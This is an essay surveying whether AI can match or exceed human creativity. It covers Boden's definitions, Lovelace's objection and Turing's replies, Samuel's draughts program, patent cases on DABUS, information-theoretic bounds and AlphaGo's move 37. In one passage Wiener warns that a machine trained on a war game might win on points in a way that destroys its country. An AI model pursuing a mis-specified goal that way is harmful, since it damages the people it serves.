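# Can AI match or exceed human creativity and invention?

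## What do creativity, invention and "exceeding human ability" mean?

Machine creativity means computers producing things that would earn a person credit for being creative, such as stories, melodies, proofs, scientific theories and designs. The dispute over whether this is possible dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do. The founders of artificial intelligence were more hopeful, and their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many remember as the birth of the field, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims (Boden, 2009, *Computer Models of Creativity*).

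Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, supplied much of the vocabulary that later writers use. She distinguished two doubts about machine creativity. One is that a computer could never "really" be creative, however well it performed, and the other is that a computer could not perform that well. Boden considered the first a philosophical question without a clear answer and the second a factual claim that is false. Evidence about what machines produce bears directly on the factual claim but may not help resolve the philosophical question.

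### What makes a proof creative

Suppose a student proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers, by a route that isn't in her textbook. To be creative, her proof has to work as well as be new, since a page of random symbols would also be new. This is what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, that a creative product is both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who remarked that there can be original nonsense. Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* reports that the article that gave the definition its usual form is still the most-cited paper in the *Creativity Research Journal*. The student's proof can still be creative even though her problem had a correct answer all along, because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes, some problems with correct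 answers demand original thinking.

"Valuable" here can mean useful, beautiful, interesting or apt, and need not mean morally good. Philosophers who discuss ingenious methods of murder and torture mostly weaken the requirement that creative things be valuable. Berys Gaut, for instance, asks only that the thing be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the requirement altogether because, they argue, an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it fails as a torture device. This is a minority position, and most research on machines assumes that value is part of creativity.

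Some writers add a third condition, surprise. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, modelled a three-part definition on patent law, under which an invention must be new, useful and not obvious. One can put numbers on the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the idea occurs to its maker at the outset, *u* its usefulness, and *v* the degree to which the maker already knew that it would be useful, each between 0 and 1. Originality is then 1 − *p* and surprise 1 − *v*, and a simple way to combine the three is to multiply them:

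creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

If any factor is zero, the score is zero. If the student writes down the proof she has memorised, *p* is close to 1, so the score is close to 0. The random symbols score 0 because *u* is 0. The third factor lowers the score when she applies an unusual technique that she already knows will succeed, because that work is expert but routine.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden distinguishes an idea that is new to its maker from one that is new to history, meaning that nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it would still be odd to say the girl lacked imagination. Every idea that is new to history is also new to its maker, but the reverse is often false. Psychologists who study how minds produce ideas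 care mostly about newness to the maker. Historians of science care about newness to history, and so do most people who ask whether AI can outdo humans.

It is surprisingly hard to establish whether something a language model writes is new to the model, which is a network that developers train to predict text. Its training text may include almost the whole Web, so a striking sentence could be the model's own or could echo a page that none of the sentence's readers have seen. When a student writes a line that resembles one in *Macbeth*, her teacher can find out fairly easily whether she has read the play.

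### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing a new idea. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. Exploring works within what she calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking whose rules determine what is possible. English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens explored that freedom when he called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Transforming changes the rules. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms in organic molecules form open strings. August Kekulé dropped that assumption and proposed that benzene is a ring, which made a whole branch of chemistry possible.

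Exploring is like turning off the motorway and finding a village that is new to the driver but already on the map, while transforming is more like re-routing the motorway.

Exploring deserves to be taken as seriously as transforming. Boden thinks it makes up the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do, and that even Mozart, or Crick and Watson, spent most of their time on it. She also concedes that there is no clear line between the two, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. Somebody has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental, so two careful people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI has transformed a field.

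### Invention and discovery

An invention is a new and workable solution to a practical problem. This definition is slightly broader than the legal usage. *Innovation and Intellectual Property*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, defines an invention as "a new solution to a technical problem", and Eurostat's *Glossary:Invention* (2021) also requires a non-obvious step and a capacity for industrial use. A discovery is the finding of something that was already true. For example, according to *Chapter II* of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners, finding that a known material withstands mechanical shock is a discovery and cannot be patented, but a railway sleeper made from that material may well be an invention.

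Mathematics fits the standard definition of creativity awkwardly. *Human Creativity and AI* (Xie, 2025) reports the view that theorems are discoveries, not products. But even if a theorem was true before anyone proved it, a mathematician still has to build the proof. Both discovering and building can satisfy the definition, so we can assess a machine's theorem without first settling the philosophical question of what numbers are.

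Patent examiners compare an invention with what people in the trade already knew. Boden mentions an AI program that, in the early 1980s, designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent. By that test the chip was new and non-obvious, but the test doesn't determine whether the program was creative.

### The product and the process

Gaut gives an example of how something new and valuable can be made without creativity. You walk through a studio and accidentally knock over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture.

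*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) bases its account on two perspectives. The functionalist perspective judges the output alone, by whether it is new, valuable and surprising. The ontological perspective considers the process and the person that produced it, and the influence of a society that supplies the tradition and judges the results. The paper points out that nature often passes the functionalist test, with shells, leaves and landscapes, though few people would call them creative.

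They argue that systems built on language models already produce new, valuable and surprising results by combining and exploring. On the ontological side, however, they find that these systems fall short, mainly because they lack interests of their own, lasting learning from experience, and intentions. The wider literature is divided along the same line. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) finds that theorists who deny that AI is creative typically do so because they require a particular process behind the work, most often conscious intentional agency. The paper argues for dropping that requirement. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) also requires a particular process, but not consciousness. Under Zeng's test, a machine would have to find out what is wrong with a situation, intervene, observe the consequences and revise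 its view of the problem.

Even on the functional side, Franceschelli and Musolesi disagree with Boden about which kinds of creativity are hard for computers. They think transforming is beyond current systems. Boden, writing before language models, thought that programs that make random changes to their own rules could already transform a style. The hard part, in her view, was stating our values clearly enough for a program to keep the good changes and discard the rest. She considered combining the hardest kind for a computer, because an apt combination draws on the huge stock of knowledge that any adult has. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge, which probably explains why Franceschelli and Musolesi rank combining as the easiest kind. The two accounts also seem to set different standards for transforming. Franceschelli and Musolesi require something like a new non-Euclidean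 geometry or an unprecedented artistic style, and they admit that a systematic test for it may be impossible to design.

### Match or exceed whom?

"Can AI exceed human creativity?" leaves out the human. There are at least four candidates.

The lowest bar for exceeding human ability is the average person. Pearson and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which AI systems outperformed most people on standardised creativity tests, which meets this bar for what those tests measure. The next bar is the best individual in a field. Boden repeats the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence, when most people cannot either. Someone who objects that a competent machine-made sonnet is not Shakespeare has switched from the first bar to the second.

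A third standard is humanity's collective output, the work of billions of people who criticised, taught and borrowed from one another over thousands of years. No individual, including Newton, has ever come near it. It may well be a fair standard for machines, though, because a company can run a great many copies of one system at once, and together they are more like a population than a single person.

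The fourth bar is the ability to open new fields by posing questions or supplying concepts that others then work on for decades. Such work can take a long time to be recognized. Boden recalls that doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for telling them to wash their hands, and that Van Gogh sold only one painting in his life. If contemporaries can misjudge work that badly, a verdict on last year's machine results will be unreliable, whether favorable or not.

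Suppose that an AI system proves a conjecture on which leading specialists have worked for fifty years without success. It has clearly exceeded the average person's ability in mathematics. It has also outdone the best mathematicians on this problem, though it may still be worse than they are at choosing problems or proving the next conjecture. The proof is very little evidence that AI can match mathematicians' collective output, because one theorem is a tiny part of what they publish in a year. And if the proof combines known techniques, however cleverly, it doesn't show that the system can open new fields. A proof that introduced a new concept, which other mathematicians then took up, would be some evidence that it can, but it might take them ten years to find out which kind of proof they had.

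Conversely, even if no AI has founded a science, we can't infer from that whether AI writes better stories than most people do.

### Three strengths of denial

Denials that AI can equal human inventiveness vary in strength as much as claims that it can. The strongest is that no machine could ever equal it. A weaker one is that present methods cannot, so success would need a new kind of machine. The weakest is that present systems do not.

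Each claim needs its own kind of support. Showing that no machine ever could requires an argument from principle, because no number of failures can prove it. A claim about present methods requires an account of how the methods work and why that blocks the result. Franceschelli and Musolesi's case against transforming is of this type. They argue that a language model samples from a probability model of human language and so stays subject to human limits. The claim about present systems only requires observing what those systems do.

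If one existing system can do something, it disproves the claims that no existing system can, that present methods can't, and that no machine can, because an existing system is a machine and uses present methods. If every existing system fails, only the weakest claim, the one about existing systems, gains much support. That claim also goes out of date quickly. In 2009 Boden could write that no current AI system had access to the rich stock of concepts that an ordinary adult builds up over a lifetime, though she added that giving a system such access was extremely difficult, not impossible in principle. Anyone who makes the same claim today needs a new argument for it.

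### Language models, checkers and agents

To weigh a claim about present methods one has to know roughly what they are. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, feed the model a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. Then they adjust the numbers slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability, and they repeat this across an enormous body of writing. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

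P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

where each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Because it draws afresh each time, it can produce sentences that occur nowhere in its training text.

After this stage, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a model may write several answers to one question, and the adjustment favours whichever scored highest. The score can come from people's ratings or from a test of whether the answer is correct. The goal of training thus changes from matching what people wrote to scoring well.

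When an automatic test supplies the score, much depends on the checker, which is any procedure that reliably tells good candidates from bad ones. The rules of chess are a checker because they determine who has won. Programmers use sets of small tests that run a piece of code and compare its results with the correct ones. Melodies and theories of history have no such checker, so people have to judge them, which is slow, and their judgements vary.

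Mathematicians can check proofs unusually strictly with Lean, a programming language for proofs. The user writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean's notation, and a computer checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. A person still has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is new or worth proving, so it establishes only part of the value that the standard definition requires.

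An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe the usual design as a loop. The language model receives the user's request, the latest result and a summary of the earlier steps. It then writes its reasoning and an action, often as code. An ordinary program runs the code and adds the outcome to the model's next input. Developers can also run several agents together, with one proposing and another criticising. An agent trying to prove a theorem might write a proof, submit it to Lean, take the error message as its next input and try again, repeating this several hundred times before a mathematician sees a draft.

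## If people build the machine, can it do more than they can?

The builder argument is the claim that because people make and teach machines, people remain the source of all that machines can do, and so machines can never surpass them. It usually turns up as a passing remark. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told the readers of *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". That is true, or very nearly, but it takes more steps to get from there to a limit on machines:

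1. People design the machine and supply its program and its data.
2. Everything the machine produces follows from its program and its data.
3. If people supply something, they are already able to produce whatever follows from it.
4. Therefore people are already able to produce everything that the machine produces.

The first two premises need only small corrections. Some machines also use sensor readings or random numbers, which their builders don't choose, but suppose this machine uses neither. The problem is with the third premise, because a pupil who has learned Euclid's axioms may still be unable to prove any of the theorems that follow from them.

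The third premise is true if "able" means able with unlimited time and paper, since a person could then carry out by hand every step that a computer carries out. But by that standard, a beginner at draughts is already able to play perfectly, because she could follow every line of play to its end. Arthur Samuel estimated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and that a machine examining three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. People who ask whether machines can outdo us are asking about people with limited time.

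A defender might instead mean that people deserve the credit for whatever follows from what they supply. But people could deserve the credit for everything a machine produces even if it does things no person can do. To show that machines can't do more than people, the defender still has to explain why people would be able to do everything their machines can do.

### What Lovelace wrote

People usually cite Ada Lovelace for the builder argument, although her own claim was weaker. Charles Babbage lectured on his Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840, and the military engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French. Lovelace translated it in 1843 and added long notes, working closely with Babbage.

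Lovelace's Note G, as reproduced in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), opens with a warning against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine's powers. It also contains her famous objection that the Engine originates nothing. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* includes more of the passage, in which she wrote that the Engine could follow mathematical analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Its job was to help people use what they already knew. She conceded, however, that people would have to rearrange mathematical truths and formulae to prepare them for the Engine. Doing so would throw new light on many subjects, so the Engine would probably influence science indirectly.

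In Note A of Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, Lovelace takes a much broader view of what the Engine could do. She thought it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music of any degree of complexity or extent" if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form that suited it. In her view, its powers were limited only by our knowledge of the laws of analysis.

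In the same note, Lovelace compares the Analytical Engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could extend a table only after a person had worked out the first entries. The Analytical Engine needed only the operations and their order, and its users need never have carried out those operations themselves. She described the analytical labour of preparing it as capital that would bring a much larger return. So she didn't believe that people could already produce whatever the Engine produced. The limit she described is on methods, because somebody has to know how to instruct the machine to perform each operation. Her notes leave open whether people could instruct a machine to find methods they don't know.

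### Turing's replies

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, answered Lovelace in the paper that proposed his imitation game. Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that nothing she knew about the Engine gave her reason to think it could learn. But he pointed out that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can think for itself, then the Engine could have too.

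Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he calculated in a hurry, made assumptions, such as that two voltages would be equal, and then forgot he had made them. He expected a critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

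Turing traced the mistake to an assumption he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make, that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were true, the third premise of the builder argument would hold, and merely working out consequences would have no value. But no mind we know works this way. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

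Turing's other reply was to propose a machine that learns. Instead of writing a program for an adult mind, he suggested writing a simpler one for a child's mind and then educating it, partly by what we now call reinforcement learning. The machine would have permanent rules, known to its builder, and others that it could learn and later lose, an arrangement he compared to the Constitution of the United States. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside the pupil, so Turing found it strange to insist that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do. In *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, Abramson (2008) argues that Turing meant the learning machines as part of his response to Lovelace, and that recognizing this helps us understand the response. In 1955, as *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* recounts, Oliver Selfridge similarly argued that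 programs might make good decisions even when the programmer didn't adequately understand those decisions.

Turing's learning machine shows that the builder's knowledge doesn't limit what the machine may come to do. But a teacher can fail to understand how a pupil thinks without the pupil being any good, so it takes an actual machine to show that one can do better than its builder.

Turing also offered a comparison with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away. In a pile above the critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were below critical size, because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply, while in a few minds one idea grows into a whole theory. The arithmetic, which he left out, is simple. If each idea leads on average to *k* others, then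 one idea leads in total to

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

ideas, counting itself, as long as *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.5 the total is 2, with *k* at 0.9 it is 10, and with *k* at 1 or more the sum has no limit. A small improvement near the threshold would therefore make an enormous difference. Turing asked whether anyone could make a machine supercritical and admitted that he had no convincing argument that they could. He called passages like this one "recitations tending to produce belief".

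### Surprise is not origination

Turing responded to Lovelace's point about whether machines can originate anything by discussing whether they can surprise people. Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, thinks he lost her point by making this change. People are surprised by rainbows and by their own arithmetic mistakes, but neither originates anything.

Delacroix tests the difference on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game upset strategic assumptions that experts widely shared, and none of them had anticipated the move's value. She calls the move "generative" but not original, because it was one of the many moves the rules allowed. Finding it took what she calls operational autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division. Originating something takes creative autonomy, the ability to question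 and change the rules and conventions themselves. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), she adds that someone who originates something has to interpret shared expectations well enough to challenge them and still make sense to others. She concluded that the learning machines of the time arguably couldn't do this, so Lovelace's remark still held.

She is right that surprise depends as much on the observer as on the thing observed. Her verdict on move 37 is harder to accept. If Lee had played it, it would still have been one of the legal moves, and his admirers would surely have called it original. His move would differ in the process behind it, so her objection bears mainly on whether a machine deserves to be called creative. She agrees that AlphaGo found a move whose value the experts had missed, which is already more than the builder argument allows.

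### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years after Turing's paper, two Americans argued about a machine that had in fact outplayed its builder. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had spent years of his spare time on a program that learned draughts. It looked a few moves ahead, assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine, and scored the positions it could reach with a sum of the form

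score = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*f*ₙ

where each *f* measures some feature of the board, such as the advantage in pieces, and each *c* is the weight given to that feature. Samuel supplied a list of features that he thought might matter. The list was incomplete and partly redundant, and he left it to the program to find the weights and even whether a feature was good or bad. In another version, the program stored positions together with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and arrived at a stored position whose score already took account of three further moves, it was in effect looking six moves ahead.

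Samuel withheld standard openings and other human knowledge of how to play well from his checkers program. He reported that the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in eight or ten hours of machine time.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took this as evidence against the popular view that a machine can only put out what people have put in. "Machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers," he wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), and this could make them dangerous as well as effective. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. He also admitted that the draughts programs were clumsy in the endgame, and he expected the brain to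 stay ahead at some level for a long time.

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves his argument that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who denied this would have to believe in magic, or believe that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes newspapers reporting the reassurance that electronic brains were no threat to man's place in the world.

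Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone put it in seems odd, because his own program found weights he hadn't put in and played better than he could. But his argument is mostly about wills and intentions, and a program can beat its author without having either. His later comments fit this reading. Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and he accused people who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings. In the same draft he granted that computers were taking over, or soon would, many tasks that people had thought only humans could do.

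The builder argument is that no machine can do what its builder can't, so a single machine that outplays its own programmer is enough to refute it. The program had not surpassed humanity at draughts. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it a milestone that never lived up to its billing, and says it left the false impression that draughts was a solved game.

### Can an effect be greater than its cause?

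A defender of the argument could still appeal to the principle that no effect can be greater than its cause. If so, no machine can be greater than the people who made it, and Samuel's program must have got its skill from him in some way we have failed to notice. René Descartes used a principle of this kind in the Third Meditation (1641) to argue that God exists. He held that the total cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. A finite mind therefore could not have produced the idea of an infinite being, so an infinite being must have put it there.

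Descartes's principle that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect helps the builder argument less than one might expect. He recognized only a few grades of reality. An infinite substance has more than a finite one, which has more than its own qualities, such as its shape. A machine that beats its builder at chess is still finite, so it has no more reality than she has. He also applied the principle to the *total* cause, which for a program's skill includes the hardware, the data and every game it has played, as well as the engineers. The engineers alone need not be as great as the skill, even if all of these together must be.

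In the Second Objections, which Marin Mersenne collected, Descartes's critics argued that sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants, although none of the three is alive. Descartes answered that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks, and that if they did have one, it must have come from some further cause. Evolution makes this answer harder to defend, because it produced reason too. Natural selection needs only copying, occasional copying errors, and unequal survival. None of these can invent anything, yet they led to people who prove theorems. One can reply, as Descartes would have, that God creates each rational soul separately, but then the case against machines rests on theology.

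A chess coach may train a pupil who ends up beating him every time. The defender will say that the pupil had a talent the coach didn't give her, which is probably true. But then a teacher's contribution doesn't limit what a pupil can do, provided the pupil also gets something from elsewhere. Samuel's program likewise got its weights from playing games, and later programs learned entire games by playing against themselves.

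Engineers had a more practical reason to believe in the principle, since a car factory is more complicated than a car. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the early electronic computers, started from the puzzle that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and, over many generations, apparently grow more complex without limit. In five lectures in 1949, he looked for a threshold of complexity above which a machine could reproduce itself and perhaps improve. The lectures became the first part of his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death.

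The design has a constructor, which builds any machine from its description, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which runs the other two. It also has a tape that describes all three. The controller first runs the constructor, which builds what the tape describes. It then runs the copier, which duplicates the tape, and puts the duplicate into the new machine so that it can do the same. Because the machine both follows the tape and copies it, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever.

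Suppose the tape also describes an extra device that the parent doesn't have. The parent will build offspring that have the device, so each of them is more complex than the parent. If an error gets into the device's description, later generations inherit it. *From Idea to Reality* explains that such inheritable changes mattered to von Neumann because he wanted to use self-reproduction to produce complex automata that could solve real problems. A growing crystal also reproduces in a way, but he considered that trivial.

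The engineers' impression was still a fair description of most machines. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* gives each system a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, but also that there is a threshold, so decline is common but not universal. Von Neumann's design refutes the principle only for complexity, which isn't the same as inventiveness, and a person or a lucky accident still has to supply the description of the extra device. Good (1962), a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, imagined giving that job to the machine. Once people had educated a machine to Newton's level, he suggested, they could teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

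### Who owns a person's achievements?

Whether a machine can do more than its builders is a separate question from who deserves credit for what it achieves. If the builders deserve the credit because they supplied everything the machine came from, then teachers might deserve the credit for their students' original work. Turing had already asked who could be sure that his own original work wasn't "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

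Newton's parents gave him his genes, his schoolmasters taught him Latin, and Kepler and Galileo supplied much of the physics. If whoever supplies the ingredients gets the credit for the result, then the credit for the theory of gravitation goes to these people and not to Newton. But they had parents and teachers too, so it doesn't go to them either. Engineers who build a machine can't use this rule to claim credit for what it produces, because they learned engineering from other people.

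Samuel tries to stop the regress with his remark about the will. In his view, people have wills and can start something new, while a machine only passes on what they started. This does stop the regress, but the argument then no longer depends on people having built the machine. If chemists assembled a human embryo from raw chemicals, and the child grew up and proved a famous conjecture, hardly anyone would say that the chemists had proved it, or that she could prove only what they could, even though they had supplied every molecule she started with. And if a computer formed by a freak accident, with no builder, Samuel would presumably still deny that it had a will. Both verdicts depend on what the child or the computer is like, not on whether someone made it.

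### Goals, data and judgement

People choose the machine's goals, which is one stronger argument for the builders' side than the fact that they built it. Samuel set the rule that his program should try to have more pieces than its opponent. If he had reversed that rule, he noted, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. Wiener agreed that the choice of goals matters greatly. He warned that a machine trained on a war game whose rules for victory differ from what a country wants may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

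People can set a goal for someone who is better than they are at reaching it. A city council can commission and inspect a bridge that no councillor could have designed. Still, choosing a goal can be inventive, especially when it opens a new field. If machines only answer questions that people put to them, then people exceed them in this respect, perhaps the most important one. We would have to observe machines to learn whether they are limited in this way, because being built by people doesn't prevent a machine from posing a good problem.

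People also supply the data. A language model trains on the writing of a great many people, so when it outperforms one of them, it may be drawing on what the others knew. Its success doesn't necessarily show that it is more talented than the person it outperformed. But this doesn't mean a machine can't go beyond its data, and Samuel's checkers program had very little human play to borrow from.

People judge what machines make, and a poem wouldn't count as good if no reader could see any value in it. But judging is often much easier than making, and most people who recognise a great novel couldn't write one. Human readers can set the standard for novels, and a machine might still meet it more often than human writers do.

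### Credit and capacity in patent law

Who deserves credit for an invention is a different question from who had the ability to make it, as patent law shows. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied in several countries for patents on a food container and an emergency light, naming DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him because the American statute describes an inventor as an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being. They said they did not need to consider the nature of invention, since they only had to interpret the statute. The UK Supreme Court also ruled in December 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person, but it did not address whether the law should protect inventions that machines make on their own.

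Thaler also argued in Britain that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The court rejected this too, so building and owning the machine did not make its output his invention in law. The court said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

Other countries treated DABUS differently, although its abilities were the same everywhere. South Africa, whose patent office doesn't examine whether an invention is new, granted a patent in 2021 that names DABUS as the inventor. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

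In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions made with the help of AI. It used a test borrowed from the rules for joint inventors, under which a person had to have contributed significantly to the invention. In November 2025 the office replaced this with guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. Examiners now ask whether a human being conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

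Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a better battery electrolyte, and it returns a formula she would never have thought of. A patent lawyer will ask whether she conceived the invention, and she has a financial reason to describe her own part as large. An American patent will name a human inventor however much of the work the machine did. The name therefore doesn't show whether she could have found the formula without the system, and a count of patents by inventor doesn't measure how inventive machines have become.

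## How can a system come to do what its makers and its training data could not?

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, recalls learning as a student that computers could never do anything new, because they are deterministic machines. Information theory turns this into the strongest technical form of the builder argument, which is that processing adds no information. One version is the data processing inequality:

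I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here W is some fact about the world, X is data that depends on it, and Y is anything someone works out from X alone. The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. If W is last summer's weather in a village, X is a farmer's diary and Y is a summary of the diary, the summary can't contain more information about the weather than the diary does.

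A similar bound applies to single objects, such as one file or one trained network:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The procedure f turns x into f(x), and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that carries out f. The constant c is the number of bits needed to join two programs, and it depends on the programming language but not on x. The proof is to run the shortest program for x and feed its output to the shortest program for f. This prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than those two programs plus the code that joins them.

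Now let x be all the data people supply and f the training method they wrote. The trained system is f(x), so it contains at most c more information than people put in.

This is true, but it limits information, not ability. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so the factors add no information beyond what a short factoring program contains. Someone who has only the number still has to find them. Trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, because 89 is the twenty-fourth prime. For a 600-digit number with two prime factors of about equal length, the same method could take around 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Much of the encryption on the Web relies on nobody being able to find such factors, even though, by the inequality, they contain almost no new information.

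K ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think this is why the classical theory misleads people about machine learning, and they propose measures for an observer with limited computing time. Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes this sum smallest:

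|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program. The second term is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the help of the program's predictions, which is large if the predictions are poor. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with that much time can learn. The second term, for the same program, measures what still looks like noise to that observer.

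On these measures, a deterministic procedure can create information. The researchers took a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated it 48 times by a fixed rule that looks only at a cell and its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under a rule that produces repeating patterns, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. Under another they made no progress, so the output looked like noise to them. Under a third they kept improving with more computing power, because its patterns are complicated but partly predictable. Each rule is a table with eight entries, so K barely distinguishes the three.

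### Predicting can be harder than writing

A language model learns to predict what people wrote, and a text can be harder to predict than to write. Learning to predict it may therefore require abilities that the writer did not use. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a detective story that names the murderer near the end. To predict the name, a model has to work out who did it from the clues. The author may never have solved a mystery, since she could pick the murderer first and add the clues afterwards.

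They also built a small version of this problem. A program made up random rules for how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, and used them to generate a long sequence. It then gave the model the sequence and only some of the rules. The best way to predict the next symbol was to estimate the missing rules from the sequence so far. The model learned to do that, even though the program that generated the data never did.

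In another experiment, researchers trained models on a large collection of human chess games. Some models saw the moves of each game and then the final position. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it, which is harder. After some further training, the models that had done the harder task were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage in a position. The two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, so the extra structure a model learns may or may not help with a particular task.

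These cases are small and artificial, and they don't show how much detective work a language model learns from ordinary text. But they refute the general claim that a system trained by imitation can learn only what those it imitates were doing.

### Self-play

AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move Delacroix declined to call original, began by imitating people. It had one network that selected moves and another that predicted the winner, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. The engineers trained it on human games, 100,000 of them by top amateurs according to Quanta Magazine (2017), then had it play against versions of itself and learn from the results.

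AlphaGo's move 37 shows what imitation alone would have missed. According to a professional's account at Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would select the move. A program that only imitated people would have played it about once in ten thousand such positions. AlphaGo also searched ahead and estimated who was winning, and both methods favoured the move. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and is describing his own company's success, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

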